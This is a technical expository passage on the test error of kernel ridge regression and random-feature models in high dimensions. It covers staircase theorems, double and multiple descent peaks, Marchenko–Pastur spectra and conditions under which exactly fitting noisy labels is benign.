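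Δ(x_i) = P>ℓ f(x_i) + ε_i,

which is exactly what is needed to hit the label. It consists of one spike per training point.

For the kernel e^t at ℓ = 1, a spike has the shape of the kernel's high-degree part, which is e^t − 1 − t up to corrections that vanish as d grows. Here t is the cosine between x and the training point. The function equals 0.72 at the training point itself. At t = 0.1, a typical value for a fresh input when d = 100, it is 0.005, or 0.7% of the peak.

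Despite its name, the spike is broad in ordinary distance. It falls to half its height at t ≈ 0.74, about 7 units from the training point, while two random inputs are typically 14 units apart. It is harmless because a fresh input will essentially never land in the region where it exceeds half its height, which contains less than one part in 10^17 of the sphere at d = 100. The remaining error comes from the far tails of the thousand spikes, which overlap everywhere and add up like random numbers. On fresh inputs, the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.3 times that of the label errors.

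The spikes fit the unlearned part of f in the same way as they fit noise. Suppose that f(x) = x_1x_2, the labels contain no noise, and κ = 1.5. The interpolator then reproduces every training label exactly, but in the limit its predictions for new inputs are close to zero and its test error is the full mean square of f. An exact fit of clean labels is therefore not evidence that the model has learned f. In this regime the interpolator can fit any labels exactly, because the eigenvalues of K are all at least about ρ and K is therefore invertible.

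The same fact controls the training error at positive λ. The vector of training residuals is

y − K(K + λI)^(−1) y = λ(K + λI)^(−1) y.

No eigenvalue of K + λI is much below λ + ρ, so Ghorbani and colleagues obtain

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f̂(x_i))² ≤ (λ/(λ + ρ))² · (E[f²] + τ²),

up to a factor that tends to one. For e^t at ℓ = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.01 leaves a training error of at most 0.02% of E[f²] + τ². The bound is 1.5% at λ = 0.1 and 34% at λ = 1, the upper end of the range that the theorem allows. Any small positive λ therefore gives a near interpolator, and the limiting test error is the same across the whole range. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because KRR fits the low-degree part of the labels almost perfectly at any of these penalties. By the decomposition, E[f²] could give way to E[(P>ℓ f)²], so for a linear target only the noise contributes to the training error.

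## Finite width, finite samples and the peaks in the test error

The approximation theorems assume unlimited data and the KRR theorems assume infinitely many neurons, but in practice a random-feature model has finite n and finite N. Its test error can peak where n is close to N, in addition to the peaks near whole powers of d that those theorems leave out. Later work has calculated the heights of these peaks.

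### The smaller of n and N sets the degree

Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the smaller of the sample size n and the number of features N determines the error of ridge regression on random features. If min(n, N) lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), the excess error should be E[(P>ℓ f)²] to leading order. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved this in 2021, in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, under the extra condition that n and N differ by at least a factor of d^δ. The theorem covers every penalty from zero to a constant, or to a multiple of n/N if N is the smaller. It also covers other input distributions, provided the kernel's eigenfunctions meet conditions that hold for the uniform distribution on the sphere.

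Misiakiewicz and Montanari put the result as a rule for the error R(n, N):

R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)}.

Here R(n, ∞) is the error of KRR with n examples, and R(∞, N) is the approximation error of N neurons. For the earlier target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 with n = d^2.5, KRR has a limiting error of 1 because it misses the cubic term. With N = d^1.5 neurons the error is 2, since the model cannot represent the quadratic term either. With N = d^2.2 the error is 1, and more neurons do not lower it.

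The proof uses a symmetry between examples and neurons. Let Φ be the n × N matrix with entries σ(⟨w_j, x_i⟩)/√N, so that the kernel matrix of the finite model is ΦΦᵀ. Exchanging the inputs and the weights transposes Φ, up to scaling, so it is enough to treat N much larger than n. In the part of Φ that comes from degrees above ℓ, each of the n rows has N nearly random coordinates. Because there are many more coordinates than rows, the rows are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so this part contributes ρI to ΦΦᵀ, as it does at infinite width. When N is much smaller than n, the same argument applies to the columns.

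A simulation at d = 50 shows the symmetry. The target was a noise-free polynomial whose parts of degree 1 to 4 contributed 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of its mean square, respectively, and the model was the minimum-norm interpolator with shifted ReLU neurons. A map of the error over n and N looked the same after swapping the two axes, with a ridge along n ≈ N. The error was still well above zero at n and N near d³, as expected, since learning the quartic part requires both to be much larger than d⁴ = 6.25 million.

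### How much width is useful

Under the max rule, a model needs only enough neurons to reach the same step as the data. If n = d^2.9, then N = d^2.1 already gives the limiting error of KRR. At the dimensions used in practice, the steps are blurred, and *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* recommends N of about n^(1+δ), which works wherever n lies relative to the steps. Adding more neurons than that does not change the test error.

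This seems to conflict with Rudi and Rosasco's 2017 theorem. They showed that, for a target in the kernel's function space, about √n·log n random features are enough for an error of order 1/√n, which is also the order KRR guarantees for the least favourable kernels. With n = 10,000 that is about 920 features. But 920 random neurons capture on average at most 18% of a quadratic harmonic at d = 100, by the bound N/B(d,k). KRR with the kernel e^t and 10,000 clean examples reduces the error on the same harmonic to about 9%.

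Both statements are true, because the bound of Rudi and Rosasco is proportional to ‖f‖_K². For this harmonic and kernel, ‖f‖_K² is about 10,000, so the bound ‖f‖_K²/√n is about 100, while the function's mean square is only 1. The theorem gives how fast the error falls for fixed d, and the max rule gives its size when d is large.

### Finite neural tangent models

For an NT model, the parameter count Nd again plays the part that N plays for random features. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, assume that Nd exceeds n by a power of log(Nd). The NT model can then fit any labels exactly, and for every λ ≥ 0 its excess error differs from that of KRR with the kernel h_NT by at most a multiple of

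(E[f²] + τ²) · √(n/(Nd)),

up to logarithms. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and N = 10,000, the square root is 0.1.

Montanari and Zhong show that K^(−1/2) K_N K^(−1/2), where K_N is the kernel matrix at width N and K is its infinite-width limit, differs from the identity by about √((n + d)/(Nd)). Every eigenvalue of K_N is therefore close in relative terms to the corresponding eigenvalue of K. In particular, the smallest stays near ρ, so the finite-width model can still interpolate. Bounding K_N − K directly gives poor results, because the eigenvalues of K range from order n down to order one, and an error that is small relative to the largest could exceed the smallest.

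In simulations at d = 20 with ReLU neurons, the error of the NT interpolator peaked near Nd = n. As N grew further, it settled at the error of the infinite-width kernel, for n = 46, 444 and 4,304. Another experiment used a linear target with d = 500 and n = 4,000. There the NT model matched ordinary linear ridge regression, which minimises

(1/d) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨β, x_i⟩)² + γ‖β‖², with γ = (λ + Var σ'(G))/(E[σ'(G)])²,

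where G is a standard Gaussian variable. For the ReLU, σ'(G) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so γ = 1 + 4λ. An NT interpolator with no penalty thus predicts like a linear regression with a penalty of 1.

The theorem covers only models with more parameters (Nd) than examples (n), although the simulations look symmetric in the two. It describes the NT model, so it applies to a trained network only if the network stays close to its linearisation.

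### The peak at N = n

In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) calculated the exact test error in the limit where n, N and d grow in fixed proportion. In this regime an RF model learns only the linear part of the target. Their formula covers every ratio N/n, including N = n, where the error of the interpolator diverges.

The peak at N = n comes from the same high-degree part of Φ that supplies the self-induced regularisation. When N is only a few times n, the rows of this part are not quite perpendicular, and the eigenvalues it contributes to ΦΦᵀ spread over the interval from ρ(1 − √(n/N))² to ρ(1 + √(n/N))². The lower end is 0.47ρ at N = 10n and 0.09ρ at N = 2n. At N = n it is zero, so the model has no ridge penalty in some directions. Interpolation divides the labels by these eigenvalues, so the output weights become very large.

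In the RF model the test error diverges even with clean labels, whereas in simple linear regression the peak comes entirely from noise. Suppose that y = ⟨β, x⟩ exactly. The neurons are not linear, so an exact fit has to make their nonlinear parts cancel at all n training points. With N = n only one set of weights does this, and the weights are huge. The nonlinear parts do not cancel at a fresh input, so the error there is large.

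Mei and Montanari tested the formula on this case with ReLU neurons, n/d = 3 and E[f²] = 1. They used penalties of 10^-8 and 10^-3 on an average of squared errors. With features divided by √N and a sum of squared errors, these correspond to λ = 3 × 10^-8 and 3 × 10^-3. Simulations at several dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, agreed closely with the formula, which gives the following limiting errors:

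| N/n | Penalty 10^-8 | Penalty 10^-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | about 150 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| N/n → ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The larger penalty is only about a thirtieth of the kernel's ρ, which is 0.091 for the ReLU, yet it removes nearly all of the peak. Far from N = n, the penalty makes almost no difference. The table also shows how much larger than n the width N must be for the error to approach its limit. With twice as many neurons as examples, the error is still six times its limit, and with ten times as many it is about 1.6 times the limit.

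Double descent is a test error curve that falls, rises to a peak where the model first fits the data exactly, and then falls again. When Mei and Montanari chose the best penalty for each width N, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily as N grew.

For very wide models the best penalty can be zero. In the wide limit the fit is linear ridge regression with γ = (λ + ρ)/c_1, where c_1 is the kernel's total weight at degree 1. The ideal γ for a linear target is the noise variance divided by the target's mean square. If the kernel's own share ρ/c_1 already exceeds this ratio, any further penalty makes the fit worse. Mei and Montanari give a more complicated expression for the critical signal-to-noise ratio, but it simplifies to c_1/ρ whatever the value of n/d. For the ReLU it is 2.75. Above that ratio the near-interpolator is the best choice, and below it a positive λ is better. (The formal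 statement in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but its plots agree with this rule.)

As in KRR, the unlearned nonlinear part of a target acts as noise. One test with n = 300 and d = 100 compared x_1 with label noise of variance 0.5 against two noiseless targets, x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2 and x_1 + x_1x_2/√2. All three have the same linear part, and the remainder, whether noise or nonlinearity, has a mean square of 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided.

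### The spectrum of a block of equal eigenvalues

The second kind of peak occurs even at infinite width, when n is close to B(d,ℓ) ≈ d^ℓ/ℓ!. The degree-ℓ part of the kernel matrix is then neither low-rank nor close to a multiple of the identity, so one has to find its whole spectrum.

Write B for B(d,ℓ), let ψ = n/B, and let Y be the n × B matrix of degree-ℓ harmonics at the training inputs. The degree-ℓ part of the kernel matrix is c_ℓ·YYᵀ/B. Because all B harmonics have the same kernel eigenvalue, each row y_i enters with coordinates of equal variance, and this makes the spectrum easy to find. Let A = YᵀY/B, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as YYᵀ/B, and let g(z) be the average of 1/(s + z) over the eigenvalues s of A. Taking the trace of (A + z)(A + z)^(−1) = I and dividing by B gives

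1 = z·g + (1/B) Σ_i u_i/(1 + u_i), where u_i = y_iᵀ(A_i + z)^(−1) y_i / B

and A_i is A without the contribution of row i. The row y_i is independent of A_i, and its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one. If the sum in u_i is close to its average, then u_i ≈ g for every i, and

1 = z·g + ψg/(1 + g).

This is a quadratic equation for g. Its solution belongs to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has density

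√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πψs) between s₋ = (1 − √ψ)² and s₊ = (1 + √ψ)²

for the eigenvalues of YYᵀ/B, together with a fraction 1 − 1/ψ of zero eigenvalues if ψ > 1. At ψ = 1 the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4.

The coordinates of y_i are not independent, because they are all functions of the same input, so the step u_i ≈ g needs a proof. Misiakiewicz (2022) proved it for every degree in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, both on the sphere and for inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. El Karoui's result, for n proportional to d, is the case ℓ = 1.

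When ψ is small, the interval from s₋ to s₊ is approximately 1 ± 2√ψ, and the density approaches a semicircle. A large symmetric matrix with independent random entries has this spectrum, and the off-diagonal entries of YYᵀ/B look like weak independent noise when n is much smaller than B. At d = 10,000 and n = 10⁶, for example, the degree-2 block has eigenvalues between 0.74 and 1.30 times c_2. Cheng and Singer had already found a mixture of the two shapes in 2013, for kernels that vary on the scale of a typical inner product, where the higher degrees add a semicircular spread instead of a nearly constant shift.

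### Multiple descent

With n = ψB, the kernel matrix has the term c_ℓ·YYᵀ/B in addition to its low-rank part and ρI, where ρ is now the weight of the degrees above ℓ. KRR still learns the degrees below ℓ and ignores those above it. At degree ℓ it performs ridge regression on B coefficients, with relative penalty

ζ = (λ + ρ)/c_ℓ.

Let S = E[f_ℓ²] be the mean square of the degree-ℓ part of f, and T = E[(P>ℓ f)²] + τ² that of everything that acts as noise. Misiakiewicz showed that

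excess error ≈ S·b + T·v + E[(P>ℓ f)²].

The bias factor b is the average of (ζ/(s + ζ))² over the eigenvalues s of A, and the variance factor v is the average of s/(s + ζ)². The equation for g gives both in closed form. With D = √((ψ + ζ − 1)² + 4ζ),

b = ½[1 − ψ + D − ζ(1 + ψ + ζ)/D] and v = ½[(1 + ψ + ζ)/D − 1].

Montanari and Zhong quote these functions for linear regression, and the same two functions apply at every degree. Hu and Lu also obtained precise formulas for n proportional to d^ℓ in 2022, as did Xiao and four colleagues. Xiao and colleagues averaged over random labels, and Misiakiewicz's proof holds for typical targets rather than for each fixed f. Extending his proof to a fixed f when ℓ ≥ 2 required a stronger result about the matrix YYᵀ/B, which was not yet available.

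As ψ grows, b falls steadily from 1 to 0. The factor v starts at 0, rises to a maximum and returns to 0. The maximum is at ψ = 1 + ζ, which is close to 1 when ζ is small, and its height is ½(√(1 + 1/ζ) − 1). For the interpolator with h(t) = e^t this gives:

| Degree ℓ | ζ | Largest v | At n/B equal to | T/S above which the error peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
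| 3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

The last column gives the condition under which the rise in v outweighs the fall in b. For x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 without noise, T/S is 2 at ℓ = 1 and 1 at ℓ = 2, so the error falls at both steps without a peak. With label noise of variance 1, the ratios are 3 and 2, and small peaks appear at both steps. If f has no part of degree ℓ, then S = 0 and there is always a peak. For example, the error on noise-free x_1x_2 rises from 1 to 1.27 at n ≈ 1.7d, where the fit is worse than predicting zero, and then returns to 1. As ζ shrinks, the threshold for T/S goes to zero and the peak grows without limit. At ζ > 0 the peak stays finite because ρI keeps the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix away from zero, which is no longer the case in the RF model when N = n.

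A larger penalty or a narrower kernel, which puts more weight on high degrees, lowers the peaks but delays learning. For h(t) = e^(4t) and ℓ = 1, ζ is 12.4 and v never exceeds 0.02, but at n = 10d this kernel leaves 32% of the mean square of a linear target unlearned, compared with 0.6% for e^t. If λ can vary with n, choosing it so that ζ equals T/S minimises the error and removes the peak.

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai introduced the term "multiple descent" for kernel interpolation before these formulas existed. They proved that the variance is at most a constant multiple of d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1) for n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). As n grows over this range, the bound falls to a minimum at n = d^(ℓ+1/2) and then rises again. At whole powers of d the bound is of order one, so it does not show whether the true error peaks there, and they argued for the peaks from simulations. But the bound allows inputs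 with independent coordinates and does not require a uniform distribution on the sphere.

### One effective penalty for every sample size

The argument for the Marchenko–Pastur law also works when the eigenvalues differ. Number the eigenfunctions of the kernel by j, with eigenvalues ξ_j, counting each degree-k eigenvalue B(d,k) times. Instead of one quadratic equation, one then gets

n = Σ_j ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*) + λ/λ*,

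with a single unknown λ*. KRR on n examples behaves roughly as if it had unlimited data and multiplied the j-th coefficient of f by ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*). The sum in the equation counts the coefficients that the fit determines, where one that is half shrunk counts as a half. The explicit penalty uses up the other λ/λ* examples. With unlimited data the factor would be ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ/n), and λ* is always larger than λ/n.

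Multiplying the equation by λ* shows where the difference comes from. Each eigenvalue ξ_j much smaller than λ* contributes about ξ_j to the product. In the middle of a step these contributions add up to ρ, so nλ* ≈ λ + ρ, which is self-induced regularisation again. The fixed-point equation also describes the transitions between steps, where part of a block of eigenvalues lies near λ*.

Let f_j be the coefficient of f on the j-th eigenfunction, and let q = (1/n) Σ_j (ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*))². Then

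excess error ≈ [Σ_j f_j² (λ*/(ξ_j + λ*))² + qτ²] / (1 − q).

The error becomes large when q approaches one, meaning that the fit uses nearly all n examples to determine coefficients that it barely shrinks.

For h(t) = e^t with d = 100, n = 1,000 and λ = 0, the solution λ* ≈ 0.00072 confirms the earlier estimates for linear coefficients and label noise. The fit also keeps 12% of each quadratic coefficient and 0.1% of each cubic one. With q = 0.16, the error on a noise-free quadratic harmonic is 0.92, compared with the staircase value of 1. For label noise alone, the formula gives 0.30τ² at n = 172, 0.19τ² at n = 1,000 and 0.45τ² at n = 7,250. The curve at d = 100 therefore has two peaks with a dip between them, but the dip does not come close to zero.

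*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* derived the formula in 2020 using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. In 2021, *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* proved that, under conditions on the kernel and data, KRR is close to ridge regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty. Its theorem for KRR does not require a gap between eigenvalues. In 2024, *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* proved the approximation for a general class of kernels, with explicit error bounds at finite n.

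For N random features the equation needs one more factor. Let M stand for the sum Σ_j ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*). Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz proved in 2024 that the error of RF ridge regression follows from the eigenvalues in the same way, with λ* determined by

(n − M)(1 − M/N)·λ* = λ.

Letting N go to infinity recovers the KRR equation. At λ = 0 one of the two brackets must vanish, so M = min(n, N), and swapping n and N leaves λ* unchanged. This is the max rule without any assumption about powers of d. The result holds for a given n and N, provided the features concentrate around their averages, and it allows infinitely many eigenvalues.

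Also in 2024, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz calculated the limiting test error for inputs on the sphere when n and N are constant multiples of any two positive powers of d. When n or N is much smaller than the other, their formula reduces to the max rule. When n and N are proportional, it shows double descent, which Mei and Montanari had established only for sizes proportional to d. Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore treated Gaussian inputs in 2025, again with methods from statistical physics. They replaced the RF model with an equivalent polynomial model, and their predicted error curves agreed with simulations over many orders of magnitude in n and N, even far from the large-d limit.

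## Why exact fitting of noisy labels can be harmless

Between the peaks near whole powers of d, the interpolator can fit noisy labels exactly with little damage to its predictions. The reason depends little on spheres or polynomials, and part of it was known before the staircase theorems. *Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) starts from an experiment that fits KRR with a Gaussian kernel to each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with one digit labelled 1 and the other −1, using about 10,000 images of 784 pixels per pair. Among the penalties 0, 0.1 and 1, zero gave the lowest test error on all 45 pairs, and on a finer grid of nine values up to 1.28 it did so on all but one. The experiment shows that an explicit penalty can be unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about noise, because very few MNIST labels are wrong.

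Liang and Rakhlin attributed the result to the curvature of the kernel. They assumed that n is proportional to d and that the target lies in the kernel's function space, and they replaced the kernel matrix with El Karoui's linear approximation. The multiple of the identity in that approximation acts as a ridge penalty, which is self-induced regularisation at ℓ = 1. For inputs whose coordinates are independent with variance one, the main term of their bound on the noise error is essentially

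(8τ²/d) Σ_j s_j/(s_j + ζ)², with ζ = ρ/h'(0),

where the s_j are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d. This is eight times the exact expression τ²v that later work derived for degree 1. A linear kernel has ρ = 0, and the bound can then become very large.

The bound does not tend to zero when n and d grow in proportion. Liang and Rakhlin note that interpolation performs poorly on spherical Gaussian inputs in this regime. For h(t) = e^t, the formula for v gives a noise error of 0.27τ² at n = 1.72d. They found that both error terms can be small if the covariance matrix of the inputs has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, and the eigenvalues decay neither too fast nor too slowly. For the kernel e^(2t) with d = 100 and n = 500, fast decay gave bounds of 14.3 for the noise error and 0.08 for the signal error, up to constant factors, while slow decay gave 0.19 and 1.6.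 With more data, once κ lies strictly between 1 and 2, the noise error vanishes even for inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

### Strong directions and a long tail

In the same year as the first staircase theorems, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined which sets of eigenvalues make interpolation harmless. They studied the minimum-norm interpolator for linear regression with possibly infinitely many features. Kernel interpolation has this form, with features √ξ_j·ψ_j, where ψ_j is the j-th eigenfunction and ξ_j its eigenvalue. List the eigenvalues in decreasing order, counting repeated ones separately. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the part of the list after position k:

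r_k = (Σ_{j>k} ξ_j) / ξ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{j>k} ξ_j)² / Σ_{j>k} ξ_j².

If this tail consists of p equal eigenvalues, the effective ranks r_k and R_k both equal p. For the infinite tail 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

To see what the ranks measure, suppose that the true function is zero, so that the labels are pure noise. Call the first k features strong and the rest weak, and write s for the tail sum Σ_{j>k} ξ_j. The weak features contribute a matrix K>k to the kernel matrix. Its diagonal entries are about s, and a single weak feature adds at most about nξ_{k+1} in one direction. If s is much larger than nξ_{k+1}, which is the same as r_k being much larger than n, no weak feature stands out and K>k is close to s·I. The noise then enters the fitted function in two places:

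- On the strong features, the interpolator acts like ridge regression with penalty s. It estimates k coefficients from n noisy labels, which costs at most about (k/n)τ².
- On a weak feature j, the fitted coefficient of ψ_j is about (ξ_j/s)·Σ_i ψ_j(x_i)ε_i, with mean square nτ²ξ_j²/s². Summed over all j > k, this gives (n/R_k)τ².

The noise is therefore harmless if the strong features are few compared with n and the tail is spread over many more than n directions. For example, with 10 strong features, 100,000 equally weak ones and n = 1,000, the noise error is about (0.01 + 0.01)τ². The weak features of two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the model can fit each training label with its own correction. A new input's weak features are nearly perpendicular to those of all 1,000 training inputs, so these corrections have little effect on its prediction.

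The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues makes this precise up to constant factors. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. The expected excess error is at least a constant multiple of

τ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

With high probability, the excess error is also at most a larger multiple of the same expression plus a signal term, which is of order ‖f‖_K²·ξ_1·√(r_0/n) when r_0 is smaller than n. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant multiple of τ². Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of spectra benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all tend to zero.

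For a fixed infinite spectrum this is a demanding requirement. Eigenvalues of the form j^(−α)·(log(j+1))^(−β) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, so that their sum barely converges. The requirement is much easier to meet when the spectrum changes with n. For example, a spectrum of p exponentially decaying eigenvalues, each with a small constant ε added, is benign exactly when p is much larger than n and the total εp is much smaller than n, though not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case. Dot-product kernels in the polynomial regime usually have infinitely many eigenvalues, but their spectrum also changes with n, because d grows.

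Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, extended the theorem to a penalty λ, which they add to the tail sum in both effective ranks. Their bound on the error from the signal is

Σ_{j>k} f_j² + Σ_{j≤k} f_j² · ((λ + s)/(nξ_j))²,

up to constants, where f_j is the coefficient of f on ψ_j. The part of f on the weak features stays entirely in the error, and the part on the strong features shrinks slightly. A larger λ lowers the noise error by raising R_k, but it also increases the shrinkage. If the eigenvalues drop sharply after position k and then stay level, and the signal is strong compared with the noise, a negative λ can even be best, since it cancels part of the penalty that the tail supplies.

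Their upper bounds drop the original theorem's requirement of independent features, but they require the eigenvalues of K>k + λI to lie within a constant factor of one another. The matching lower bounds again assume independent features, and the one for the signal term also averages over random signs of the coefficients. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) has since reduced part of its error bound for two-class classification to the same expression as the noise term.

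### The effective ranks of a dot-product kernel

The eigenvalues of a dot-product kernel come in blocks, so the natural place to split them is at the end of a block. For h(t) = e^t and d = 100, r_k is 171 just after the constant function and falls to 71 when one linear function remains in the tail. At k = 101, the tail contains only polynomials of degree 2 and higher, and r_k jumps to about 7,200. With n = 1,000 examples, this split satisfies r_k > 7n, while any earlier split would leave linear functions in the tail with much larger eigenvalues than the rest.

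In general, for n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), let k be the number of independent polynomials of degree at most ℓ, which is about d^ℓ/ℓ!. The tail sum is then ρ, the total weight of the higher degrees. Degree m contributes c_m²/B(d,m) to the sum of squared eigenvalues, where c_m is its total weight, and B(d,m) is smallest at m = ℓ + 1. Therefore

R_k = ρ² / Σ_{m>ℓ} (c_m²/B(d,m)) ≥ B(d,ℓ+1),

and the noise error is at most of order

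τ² (d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1)).

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai obtained the same two terms for their multiple-descent bound.

The sum k/n + n/R_k is smallest at n = √(k·R_k), where it equals 2√(k/R_k). For the kernel e^t at d = 100 this gives:

| Step ℓ | Strong features k | R_k | Best n | Noise error at the best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,200 | 1,015 | 0.20τ² |
| 2 | 5,150 | 288,000 | 38,500 | 0.27τ² |
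| 3 | 176,750 | 6.6 million | 1.08 million | 0.33τ² |

A sample of 1,000 is thus almost the best choice on the first step, with a noise error of (0.101 + 0.098)τ². The more accurate formula based on λ* gives 0.19τ². Towards the ends of the step, the simple sum overestimates the error, giving 0.60τ² instead of 0.30τ² at n = 172 and 0.72τ² instead of 0.45τ² at n = 7,250.

The error from fitting noisy labels exactly is smallest when the sample size n is of order d^(ℓ+1/2), and this minimum shrinks only like 1/√d. At d = 100 it is small but not negligible, and it grows each time ℓ increases by one.

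### Two meanings of "harmless"

The noise error is only part of the excess error, so it can be small in two different situations. In one, the excess error tends to zero and the interpolator converges to the true function f despite the noise. In the other, the interpolator does as well as ridge regression with the best possible penalty, although both leave much of f unlearned.

The staircase theorem always gives the weaker of these two guarantees, because the limiting error, E[(P>ℓ f)²], is the best that any penalty can achieve. The overfitting is benign in the strict sense only if this error is zero, which requires f to be a polynomial of degree at most ℓ or to approach such a polynomial as d grows.

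The benign conditions of Bartlett and colleagues treat the size of the signal, ‖f‖_K, as fixed, so they don't settle whether exact fitting is harmless. In the example with e^t, d = 100 and n = 1,000, r_0/n is 0.0027. But a linear function with mean square one has ‖f‖_K² ≈ 100, so the signal term ‖f‖_K²·ξ_1·√(r_0/n) is about 5, or five times the function's mean square. For a quadratic harmonic it is over 500. The bound of Tsigler and Bartlett is much better suited to this spectrum. It gives a signal error of about 0.005 for the linear function and the full mean square for the quadratic one, which agrees with the staircase.

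*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the weaker meaning of "harmless". It defines the cost of overfitting as the test error of the interpolator divided by the test error of ridge regression with the best penalty. This ratio can be close to one even when both errors are large.

Their bound on the cost follows in a few lines from the formula with the effective penalty λ*. Adding the noise variance of a fresh label to the excess error gives

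test error ≈ [Σ_j f_j² (λ*/(ξ_j + λ*))² + τ²] / (1 − q),

where q measures how much of the sample the fit uses up. Raising λ raises λ*, so the expression in square brackets grows. The factor 1/(1 − q) is never below one. The test error at the best penalty is therefore at least the value of the square brackets at λ = 0, which is the interpolator's test error multiplied by (1 − q_0), where q_0 is the value of q at λ = 0. Hence

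cost of overfitting ≤ 1/(1 − q_0).

The right-hand side depends on the kernel, the input distribution and n, but not on f. The bound is exact for f = 0, because the best penalty is then infinite. The bound also holds for every penalty between zero and the best one.

Zhou, Vardi and colleagues then connect this factor with the effective ranks. For any k below n whose R_k is larger than n,

1/(1 − q_0) ≤ (1 − k/n)^(−2) · (1 − n/R_k)^(−1).

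At d = 100 and n = 1,000, with the split after the linear functions, the bound on the factor is 1.37 and its actual value is 1.19. So for any target, the interpolator's test error is at most 19% above that of tuned ridge regression.

The gap can be much smaller for a particular target. For x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 with noise variance 1, the formula gives a test error of 3.23 for the interpolator and 3.11 for the best penalty, λ ≈ 1.3, a ratio of only 1.04. Always predicting zero would give 3.92. Fitting the noise is nearly harmless here compared with using the best penalty, but both methods predict poorly because they learn little of the quadratic term and nothing useful about the cubic one.

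Most of the ingredients of this result are older. The block spectrum and the polynomial regime come from Ghorbani and colleagues and their successors, and the effective ranks come from Bartlett and colleagues. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues use the earlier staircase theorems to show that τ² + E[(P>ℓ f)²] is the limit of the test error and not merely an upper bound. They add the comparison with tuned ridge regression at every n and for every target, including targets outside the kernel's function space. Their starting formula was not rigorous for kernels at the time, because they assumed that the features behave like Gaussian variables.

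### Kernels whose features are not independent

The linear theory does not automatically apply to kernels. On the sphere, x_1 and x_2 determine the feature x_1x_2, so the features are far from independent. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the features of the tangent kernel violate their independence assumption. Tsigler and Bartlett still require features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, uniformly in all directions. Barzilai and Shamir observe that spherical harmonics violate this condition too, because even for d = 3 their third moments grow without limit as the degree rises. They also give an example with a Gaussian kernel on one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, where every moment of order three or higher grows without limit.

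Barzilai and Shamir replaced these assumptions with a condition on the lengths of the feature vectors. For every input x, the sum of ψ_j(x)² over the strong features must be at most a constant multiple of its average, k, with similar bounds for the weak features. Individual features may then have heavy tails. Dot-product kernels on the sphere satisfy the condition exactly if the split between strong and weak features is at the end of a block, because the squares of all degree-m harmonics add up to B(d,m) at every point.

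Their theorem for the sphere concerns the minimum-norm interpolator with n of order d^κ, where κ is not a whole number and ℓ is the whole number below it. The kernel must give positive weight to degree ℓ and to some degree above 2κ. Up to constants, the excess error is then at most the sum of

- the noise error τ²(d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1)),
- the unlearned part E[(P>ℓ f)²], divided by the allowed probability of failure, and
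- a term for the low-degree part of f, which shrinks like (d^ℓ/n)².

The target f need not lie in the kernel's function space, so the overfitting is benign in the strict sense if f has only components of degree at most ℓ.

Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Barzilai and Shamir split the kernel matrix into a low-rank part and a part close to a multiple of the identity, and use the same block spectrum. They add a rate of convergence under weaker conditions. The kernel's weights on the polynomial degrees may shrink as d grows, and with small changes the theorem also allows some of these weights to be zero, as in the tangent kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms. Their general bound covers any sample size, dimension and penalty, including fixed dimension, where interpolation usually does harm.

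An upper bound of a constant times E[(P>ℓ f)²] is less precise than the staircase theorem, which gives the limiting error exactly. The bound cannot even show that the interpolator is better than predicting zero. Some of the precision is lost because Barzilai and Shamir bound the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix from below using only a part of the tail with effective rank above n², which here means the degrees above 2κ. For e^t at d = 100 and κ = 1.5, these degrees have a total weight of 0.05, compared with ρ = 0.71 for the whole tail. The closed-walk argument of Ghorbani and colleagues is harder but keeps all of ρ.

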